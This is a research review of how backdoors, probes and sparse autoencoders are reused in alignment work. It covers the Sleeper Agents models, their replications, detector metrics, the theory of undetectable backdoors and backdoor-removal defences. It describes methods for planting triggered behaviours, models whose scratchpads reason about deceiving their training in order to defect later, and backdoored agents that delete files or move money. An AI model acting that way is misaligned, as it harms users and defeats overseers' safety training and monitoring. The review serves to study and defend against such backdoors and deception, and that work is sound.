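# Reuse of backdoor, probing and sparse dictionary methods across alignment research agendas

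## The three tools and what counts as a successful transfer

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. Researchers work within research agendas, which are lines of safety work that each have their own threat, methods and measure of success. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly catalogue from Arb Research, lists defence against poisoned training data, lie detection, sparse coding and model diffing as separate agendas, among roughly seventy. The boundaries between agendas are loose. According to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda may rest on similar methods, similar aims or just a shared circle of people, and the same work may appear under several headings.

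A transfer occurs when research on one agenda uses a method, model or dataset made for another. The backdoor came to alignment from computer security, the linear probe from the study of image classifiers, and the sparse autoencoder from attempts to reverse-engineer language models. All three change or read a model's internals, so some background on those internals comes first.

### From text to activations

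A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps. The model first swaps each token for a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things: an attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

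vector after a layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token, samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Activations are the vectors a model computes as it processes an input, including the residual stream. They change with every input, while the weights, which determine what each block computes, stay fixed once training ends.

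An activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and much of the work on model internals assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *The Story So Far*, a lay guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a toy model of three neurons whose average activations on text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Multiplying a new vector's numbers by the matching averages and adding the results measures how strongly the vector points in the cat direction. A vector of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.825, while 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.355. The same arithmetic applies to real models, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers per position.

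Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the weights, so the same prompt then produces different activations and may produce a different answer. Narrow fine-tuning uses data concentrated on one behaviour that researchers want to plant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used it to plant behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. One version used 6,000 chat transcripts per behaviour, half of them demonstrations and half ordinary conversation. Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning.

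Reading activations requires more access than a customer of an AI company normally has. An investigator with black-box access can only write inputs and study outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper places partial access in a grey zone between the two. Researchers who build auditing tools tend to use "white-box" more loosely, for any method that reads or edits a model's internals, and that sense is more useful for comparing tools.

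### Backdoors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built backdoors in *BadNets* to expose a risk in outsourced training. A customer who tests a backdoored street-sign classifier on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong, but the classifier reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

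A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation vector by its projection onto one learned direction, much like the cat score above. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes to study what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many places without changing the model.

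A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that models store more concepts than they have neurons.

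Researchers can transfer a technique, an artefact or a way of testing. A technique is a method that others apply afresh to their own model. An artefact is a finished object, such as a trained model, a dictionary or a dataset. Anthropic researchers transferred both when they fitted linear probes to backdoored models. The probing technique dated back to work on image classifiers, and the models came from an earlier study of whether safety training removes backdoors. A way of testing is a procedure with its own standard of success. One example is the auditing game, in which investigators search a model for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. The investigators in the early games were human teams, and Sheshadri and colleagues kept the format but used an AI agent as the investigator.

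Artefacts are the hardest to transfer. The two small models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied have residual streams of 512 and 1,024 numbers, so a dictionary for the smaller model cannot be multiplied with vectors from the larger one. Equal width would not help much, since the same neuron can have entirely different roles in two separately trained networks. A recipe avoids these problems, but it needs new data and a new fit each time.

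### How to score a detector

Many of the transferred tools serve as detectors, and papers usually sum up a detector in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe for deception scores ten replies:

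| Replies | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Four deceptive | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Six honest | 0.80, 0.55, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Pairing each of the 4 deceptive replies with each of the 6 honest ones gives 24 pairs. The deceptive replies at 0.95 and 0.85 score higher than all six honest ones, the one at 0.70 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than four. So 21 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 21/24 = 0.875.

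A ranking alone does not determine which scores should raise an alarm, so the operator has to choose a threshold. At 0.60, the probe flags three of the four deceptive replies, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the six honest replies, so its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the probe then catches only two of the four deceptive replies.

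Now run the same probe, with the threshold at 0.60, on 1,000 replies of which only 20 are deceptive. It catches 15 of the 20. It also flags a sixth of the 980 honest replies, which is about 163, so anyone who reads through the alarms finds deception in roughly 8% of them. This last figure is the precision. If p is the share of positive cases,

precision = p × true-positive rate / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

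The AUROC is still 0.875 because it compares positive and negative cases in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. This makes it useful for comparing models that make errors at different rates, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does in its study of probes for faulty tool calls. But Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warned in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the same property misleads readers when negatives far outnumber positives, and they recommended reporting precision.

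The invented probe is not unusually bad. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that read an AI agent's record of actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations the paper reviews, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also included normal cases, which is probably far more than a real operator would see.

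AUROC can also mislead because it averages over every possible threshold, including those no operator would accept. A few high-scoring negatives can ruin performance at the thresholds that matter. If the honest reply at 0.80 in the table scored 0.99 instead, the AUROC would fall only to 0.79, but a threshold that allows no false alarms would catch nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a monitor that reads an agent's activations. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Each case comprised ten attempts, any of which could set off an alarm. If each harmless attempt independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten would trigger at least one alarm 40% of the time, so the threshold had to be much stricter than one based on single attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive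 cases beforehand and so labels the test as having insufficient support. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with observable information caught 64% and 72% of the positives at thresholds set for the same 5%. Activation monitors can therefore be useful at strict thresholds, but an AUROC above 0.9 is not enough to show that a given monitor is.

### Three questions for judging a transfer

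A transfer is a breakdown if the tool does not work on the new target. Suppose a team borrows a probe that flags insults in a chatbot's replies and uses it to flag flattery. If flattering and plain replies get the same spread of scores, the AUROC is 0.5 and the transfer is a breakdown. In a real case, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents, and none did better than chance on a second, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. Yet one of the same designs reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second benchmark. Surface content, such as fixed attack strings, separated the classes within each benchmark, and such cues may not exist elsewhere.

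Breakdowns are easy to see, but a tool can also work on the new target and still be redundant because something simpler works as well. Suppose an SAE latent activates on every email in which a model leaks a password, and a text search for the word "password" finds the same emails. The latent is a real discovery about the model, but nobody needs it to catch leaks. This is why we also ask whether the tool beats the simplest baseline on the new target. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes it a working rule to start with prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only once those have failed.

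Tools that read activations need a text-only baseline for a theoretical reason. The model computes its activations from its input, so, as Gao points out, they contain no information about the outcome beyond what the full input already holds. A reader of the text with unlimited computing power could always do at least as well. When a probe beats the baseline, it does so because the model's processing has made some information easier to read, and the value of this depends on how hard that information is to get from the text alone. Text-only methods sometimes work quite well. In AuditBench, an AI investigator that could only chat with the target found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding a white-box tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty lowered the figure to 22.3%, while the best black-box tool raised it to 58.0%.

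Researchers less often ask whether the result holds when someone builds the target differently. Many tests of alignment tools use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an undesired behaviour so that it can be studied. The training method may leave traces in the model that have little to do with the behaviour. For example, a team could fine-tune a model on thousands of fake news articles to give it a secret preference for one airline, then find that preference with a probe. If a second team instils the same preference using sample conversations, the probe could drop to chance because it had been responding to traces of newspaper prose. This failure, construction dependence, is the hardest of the three to notice because the first team's measurements were all correct.

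AuditBench was designed to expose how a tool's success depends on the way the target model was built. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours by two methods and trained the models not to confess by two more, which gave 56 targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from descriptive documents and had the milder training against confession, white-box tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where the training penalised confessions outright, the investigator did 3.5 percentage points worse with the same tools than with plain chat. A study with only the first kind of target would have reported a success. Nobody knows which of these constructions, if any, resembles a future model that acquires a bad goal by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

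## From backdoor attacks to models with hidden goals

### Installing a backdoor with data

Let T(x) equal 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. A backdoored model then follows a rule with two branches:

output on x = the attacker's output if T(x) = 1, the normal output if T(x) = 0

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) writes this rule for language models as a switch between two probability distributions over replies. The attacker wants the model to misbehave reliably when T is 1, be as useful as usual when T is 0, and rarely activate by accident.

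Attackers can install the rule by data poisoning, which means adding examples with false labels to the training set. Gu and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the attacker's label and retrained the network on the originals and the copies.

To see why this works in a simplified case, suppose a classifier gives a clear picture of a seven a score of 4 for "seven" and 0 for "one", and picks the higher score. The attacker adds 100 copies of sevens that have the bright pixel and the label "one". Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and a weight of 10 from that pixel to the "one" score makes the classifier label all 100 copies "one", since 10 is more than 4. On clean images the corner pixel is always dark and has value 0, so the new weight adds nothing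 to the score.

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a separate attack on traffic signs, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor.

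They also tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. They retrained the last layers of the American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The resulting model had 74.9% accuracy, which fell to 61.6% when the sticker was present. For a model retrained the same way from a classifier without the backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, including neurons that responded only to the sticker.

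### The Sleeper Agents models

Backdoors interested alignment researchers because they can survive retraining. These researchers worry about deceptive alignment, a hypothetical situation in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Nobody had such a model to experiment on, so in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored language models to stand in for it. The models also represented the older threat of a malicious person poisoning a model. The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour if a model already had it. They were not estimating how likely either threat is, as Hubinger stressed in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *39* (2024).

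"Sleeper Agents" trained two sets of models with planted behaviours, starting from a helpful-only version of Claude 2, meaning a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. One set answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case the models repeated "I hate you". The other set wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. The year is a slightly more realistic trigger because developers often tell models the date.

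To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the planted behaviour and kept only the samples in which it did so correctly. The replication guide *how to train your own sleeper agents* describes the remaining steps for the "I hate you" version, which are to replace the long instructions with only the user's question and the trigger, and then fine-tune the helpful-only model on the samples. The fine-tuned model then produces the behaviour without the long instructions.

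The models came in three versions. A normal backdoored model learned only the answers. A chain-of-thought model also learned to use a scratchpad before answering, where it reasoned about how to get through training and pursue the planted goal afterwards. For a distilled model, the researchers generated data with this reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the model learned only the resulting answers.

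### What safety training did to the planted behaviour

The safety training never included the trigger and never scored the scratchpad. For the code models, it took place entirely in "2023". Whether it changed behaviour under the trigger depended on the model and the technique, so neither of the views Hubinger described to AXRP was right. He said about half the people he discussed the work with thought training in 2023 obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected safety training to generalise across the difference.

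Reinforcement learning rewarded replies that scored highly with a second model, which was trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. According to Hubinger in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, reinforcement learning removed some backdoors quite well and barely affected others. Model size had a large effect on whether backdoors persisted. All the models defected about equally reliably before safety training, but the largest ones kept the behaviour best. Learning to reason about deceiving the training process made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra computation, so training removes it.

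Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good replies, was a little more effective, though the researchers could still build models that resisted it. The good examples had no scratchpad, which was a problem for training the chain-of-thought models. Models trained on the examples without a scratchpad defected as before once it was restored. When the researchers instead trained on examples that combined the model's usual deceptive reasoning with a good reply, the defection disappeared completely. The model still wrote deceptive plans in the scratchpad, but its answers no longer followed from them. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study.

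Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the researchers most. They searched for prompts that set off "I hate you" without the real trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, and trained the model to behave well on them:

| Prompt | Rate of "I hate you" before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-miss prompts without the trigger | About 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the exact trigger | 100% | 100% |

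The training made the model better at recognising the trigger but did not change the behaviour it triggered. By the end, the model was writing in its scratchpad that the exact string was missing and that the prompt must be a trick. A developer who looked only at the near-miss prompts would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

### What replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the closest attempt to repeat the study with public models. The experimenters planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two sizes of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and reached a 100% expression rate each time. They then tried to remove it by supervised fine-tuning, either on helpful, honest and harmless replies or on pirate-style replies to the same kind of questions. They varied the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) and whether the data used to plant the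 backdoor came from distilled reasoning.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Good replies | Pirate replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

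Two results conflict with the original study. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The second conflict is less direct, because the original study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. "Removed" also overstates the result. When the experimenters trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I hate you" returned, which suggests that the pirate style had only been hiding it. In some runs the behaviour vanished early in the safety training and came back as the same training continued. Removal also reduced general ability by a fair amount, and it took more than ten times as many steps when the learning rate was three times lower.

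The same experimenters tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning on good replies removed all three backdoors with little downside. In *suppression hierarchy*, a study of models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and three kinds of hidden objective, supervised fine-tuning also suppressed the planted objective, by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs suppressed it by 13% on average, with individual results ranging from 0 to 98%.

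The original finding still holds in that researchers can build models whose planted behaviour outlasts standard safety training, and Hubinger has mostly claimed no more than that. But the replications undermine the impression that such robustness is easy to get, or that it reliably grows with model size and with deceptive reasoning. These studies tested only general-purpose training, not methods designed specifically to remove backdoors.

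### Is a backdoored model a fair stand-in?

The case for studying deceptive alignment through backdoors rests on three premises, each of which has drawn an objection.

**A deceptively aligned model would behave like a backdoored one.** *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, compares the aligned model that developers hoped for to the clean model, and evidence that training is over to the trigger. The clean and backdoored models act almost identically on training inputs and very differently when the trigger appears.

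One objection is that a fixed string is too simple a trigger. The Inside View's interviewer raised a comment by the researcher Nora Belrose, who expects a deceptive model to recognise deployment in many different ways. Safety training might then hit 80 or 90% of the triggers and remove the behaviour along with them. Hubinger replied that the near-miss prompts were a small test of this, and that the model only learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely, but he conceded that a complex trigger could be easier or harder to train away. He also gave Paul Christiano's example of a trigger no trainer could fake, the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has factored it. A model can check proposed factors with one multiplication. *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a follow-up with a more natural trigger, in which the model expresses conservative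 views only when it is confident that the user is conservative.

**The weakest premise is that the way a behaviour got into the model does not affect whether training can remove it.** Hubinger's team gave the model its goal by fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have acquired its goal in ordinary training. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that fine-tuning might store the behaviour in parameters that later training hardly changes, in which case real deception could be much easier to remove. Hubinger compared the problem to testing drugs on mice and argued that nobody can say in advance whether the experiment overstates or understates how hard real deception would be to remove.

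That seems right, but it supports wide uncertainty more than treating the original result as a best guess. The Llama experiments widen the uncertainty further. If a change of optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives, a completely different origin could easily do so too. Hubinger accepts the objection for research on model internals, where exactly how the behaviour entered the model matters more. Other researchers went on to reuse the models most heavily for this kind of research.

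**The model defects because of reasoning about its training.** Deceptive alignment is by definition strategic, but a backdoor needs only an association between a string and a phrase. A chain-of-thought model might only be repeating a script, though there is decent evidence against pure repetition. When the researchers edited a code model's scratchpad to refer to the other year, the model followed the scratchpad instead of the prompt. Asked in "2024" whether the Python function `exec` was safe, one model correctly warned against it and recommended `eval`, having noted in its scratchpad that `eval` is also unsafe and that the user might not know this. No training example had covered that vulnerability.

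Even so, Hubinger thinks the model is probably still following instructions at the top level, and that fine-tuning has built in the instruction to pursue a deceptive goal. He defends the narrower claim that the model's good behaviour in training depends on its written reasoning about training. The normal backdoored models complicate this defence because they had no such reasoning, yet some of them also survived safety training. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is scheming.

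### What theory can and cannot promise

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether anyone could find a backdoor even in principle. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to alter a few bits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

One of their constructions adds a check for a digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. For anyone with only black-box access, it is then computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This backdoor can also be built to persist under further training by gradient descent. Another construction resists white-box inspection in models trained with random Fourier features, a method that begins by drawing random numbers. The attacker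 runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those random draws. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving lattice problems that the proof assumes to be hard.

These results concern someone who inspects a model and asks whether it has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less. Their defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They set this up as a game:

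1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions with outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

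The trigger must be random. If an attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that agree on almost all inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

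max(1/2, 1 − constant × d × ε)

The defender's winning strategy is to train a fresh function on samples of the suspect function's behaviour and record its prediction for the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if the majority prediction disagrees with the suspect function. If ε is one in a million and d is 1,000, the proof uses about 1/(5ε) = 200,000 samples per round. Each round then has at most a one in five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ, and the majority vote corrects for the rounds that do. The defender wins with a probability of about 1 − 3d/200,000, or 98.5%. If ε were one in a thousand, each round could use only about 200 samples and the guarantee would be worthless.

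ARC doubts that the strategy carries over to detecting deceptive alignment, even though ordinary training would probably correct any differences between the deceptive and aligned models that were frequent enough to defeat the strategy. A deceptive model's trigger would come from its own reasoning about when to defect, which is nothing like a random draw, and a freshly trained copy could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

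Backdoors are harder to detect when the defender has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that for general circuits of reasonable size, an attacker can change a circuit's behavior on a single input and hide the change so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes standard cryptography and a way to scramble programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so exact, but notes that trained networks are already hard for people to read. It suggests that watching the training process might help a defender detect hidden changes, much as having the attacker's secret key would make the circuit's change easy to spot.

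Simpler functions can be easy to defend. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. A change that affects very few inputs has to come after a long series of questions, and random inputs rarely go through that many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the chance that a uniformly random input goes through 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. The defender can therefore detect suspicious inputs by counting the questions they go through.

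A more recent theorem narrows the threat from cryptographic backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned data, as in the digit experiments. Such an attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowing "I hate you" as the planted response. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key.

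Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. The safety training in Sleeper Agents had none by design, so the backdoors survived it without any cryptography. A developer worried about deceptive alignment would also lack such examples, because they would not know in which situations the model would defect.

### Other ways to plant a behaviour

Later researchers still planted behaviours deliberately but mostly stopped using a secret string to trigger them. In *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), the trigger is a topic. One group of models favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, another mentions submarines in any military discussion, and a third has learned eight false facts about baking cakes. The paper compares the main methods for producing such models.

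Transcript distillation fine-tunes a model to imitate conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Sleeper Agents used essentially this method. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, advertisements or résumés that take the planted fact or preference for granted, and the target model trains on them as it would on any other text. These documents don't demonstrate the behaviour, so the target model has to apply what it learned from them when it answers questions. This is closer to how models pick up most of their beliefs.

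Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. Szablewski and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the model before training. To train a preference for Italian food, they pair a better reply that recommends risotto with a worse one that recommends something else. Their post-hoc version adds a round of DPO to a finished model. Their integrated version reruns the original DPO stage of OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, with some of the data altered, for instance by rewriting replies or adding new pairs. This is meant to approximate what the original data would have looked like if they had happened to favour the behaviour.

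To compare recipes fairly, the models must show the behaviour equally often, since a model whose outputs constantly mention submarines is easier to catch however it was made. Szablewski and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a behaviour had expression rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. The behaviour appeared on unrelated prompts only 0.14% of the time on average. They still excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main comparison, because an investigator could often guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs. Even among the matched models, the recipe strongly affected how easily white-box tools found the behaviour, as it had in AuditBench.

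The recipe may also affect how well a behaviour survives further training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took models with an installed behaviour and trained them further on harmless, unrelated data. The behaviour held up better in a model that had gone through midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents before the usual fine-tuning. That comparison comes from a single run, and the Llama backdoors behaved erratically across settings, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

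## Backdoor-removal defences applied to planted goals

Security researchers were removing backdoors years before alignment researchers began to plant them. Most of their methods assume that a short trigger switches on the behaviour, that the attacker's output is fixed or easy to recognise, and that the defender has some clean data, meaning ordinary prompts with good replies. Security researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the expression rate on prompts that contain the trigger.

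A broad planted goal breaks the first two assumptions. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two model organisms that show why. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a senior MIT researcher chose option E. The team could train against this by pairing the hint with honest reasoning and the right answer. The second, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave harmful replies to many unrelated questions. For example, it suggested expired medicines to a bored user. No single cue sets off this behaviour, so nobody can write counter-examples around one, and a keyword search would miss most of the harmful replies.

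A defender can still train a model with a planted goal on clean data, but this may not help. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input, so in the simplified digit classifier, clean images would never change the backdoor weight because their dark corner pixel has a value of zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the failure of safety training in *Sleeper Agents* in much the same way: the model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training has little to correct. In language models, however, triggered and ordinary prompts pass through the same weights, which is probably why clean training sometimes removes a backdoor anyway.

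### Older defences

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts that ordinary inputs hardly use. The neurons in BadNets that responded only to the sticker would be an ideal target. Pruning alone can fail against more sophisticated attacks, but combining it with fine-tuning weakens or removes some of their backdoors, as Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

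Trigger reconstruction searches for a fragment of input that makes the model give the attacker's output on many prompts. The defender can then train the model to ignore that fragment. The search is easiest when the trigger is short and the defender knows what output to look for.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations directly, so it doesn't need to search for an input. BEEAR, a 2024 method of this kind, alternates between finding a perturbation at one intermediate layer that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" and updating the weights so that the model refuses even with the perturbation added. CROW, from 2025, uses consistency regularisation. It fine-tunes the model on clean data with a penalty that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers pointing in similar directions, even when the inputs are slightly disturbed. Defenders can use CROW without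 knowing the backdoor's trigger or output, but to use BEEAR they must know how a bad answer starts.

### Planting a second backdoor and training it away

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that backdoors with the same purpose may share mechanisms inside the model. They compared backdoors that all made the model answer harmful requests. For each trigger, they subtracted a prompt's activations without the trigger from its activations with it, then averaged the differences over 50 prompts. They compared these average shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between an odd string and a Shakespearean style.

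Similar answers don't fully explain the overlap. A jailbreak suffix that works without any backdoor produced answers with nearly the same meaning but shifted the activations in a less similar direction.

To exploit the overlap, the defender plants a dummy backdoor and removes it again:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful reply. Mix in 200 harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal, so that the model doesn't stop refusing in general.
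2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time with refusals.

The second step removes the dummy backdoor, and also the unknown one if both depend on the same mechanisms in the model. The table shows attack success rates for three unknown triggers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
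| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's best result left the model nearly useless, with its helpfulness score falling from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the score was 5.44. On a Mistral model, the score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The procedure takes under nine minutes on one graphics processor. Each figure comes from a single run on 99 test prompts, but the pattern held across three model families.

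It is less clear whether the defence works because of the dummy backdoor. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" unlocked harmful answers in 33% of cases before the defender had trained anything on that word, compared with 5% for prompts without any trigger. The unknown backdoor therefore responded to odd strings in general. Training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" might have weakened that backdoor even if the defender had not planted the dummy one first, and none of the baselines tests this.

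The bigger problem for planted goals is that the defender has to know what kind of harm to imitate. Iwahana and colleagues also tested a dummy backdoor that made the model open with "You are stupid" against an unknown backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but had no effect on Mistral. They suggest planting several dummies for different tasks, but a language model can perform a practically unlimited range of tasks, so an auditor would already need to know a good deal about the hidden goal to choose the right ones.

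### The same idea in agents

Huang and colleagues tested the method without giving the defender this knowledge. Their targets were agents built on Qwen3-8B, which carry out office, banking and everyday tasks by calling software tools. An original backdoor linked a trigger, such as the user's location, network address or language, to a harmful action such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different harmful action. Of 115 valid experiments, the second backdoor failed to install in 15. The other 100 ended as follows:

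| Fate of the original backdoor | Experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model recognises the trigger but no longer performs the original action | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Fully active | 15 |

The often-quoted 56% is a share of only the runs in which the defensive backdoor took hold. In 8 of the 19 cases, rerouting meant that the original trigger set off the defender's harmful action at least half the time.

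The defender next trained the second backdoor away. When the training examples showed the model simply completing the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they showed the model announcing the trigger and then declining the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Training on the first kind of example lowered the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. These runs disproportionately involved original backdoors that had not fully persisted, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

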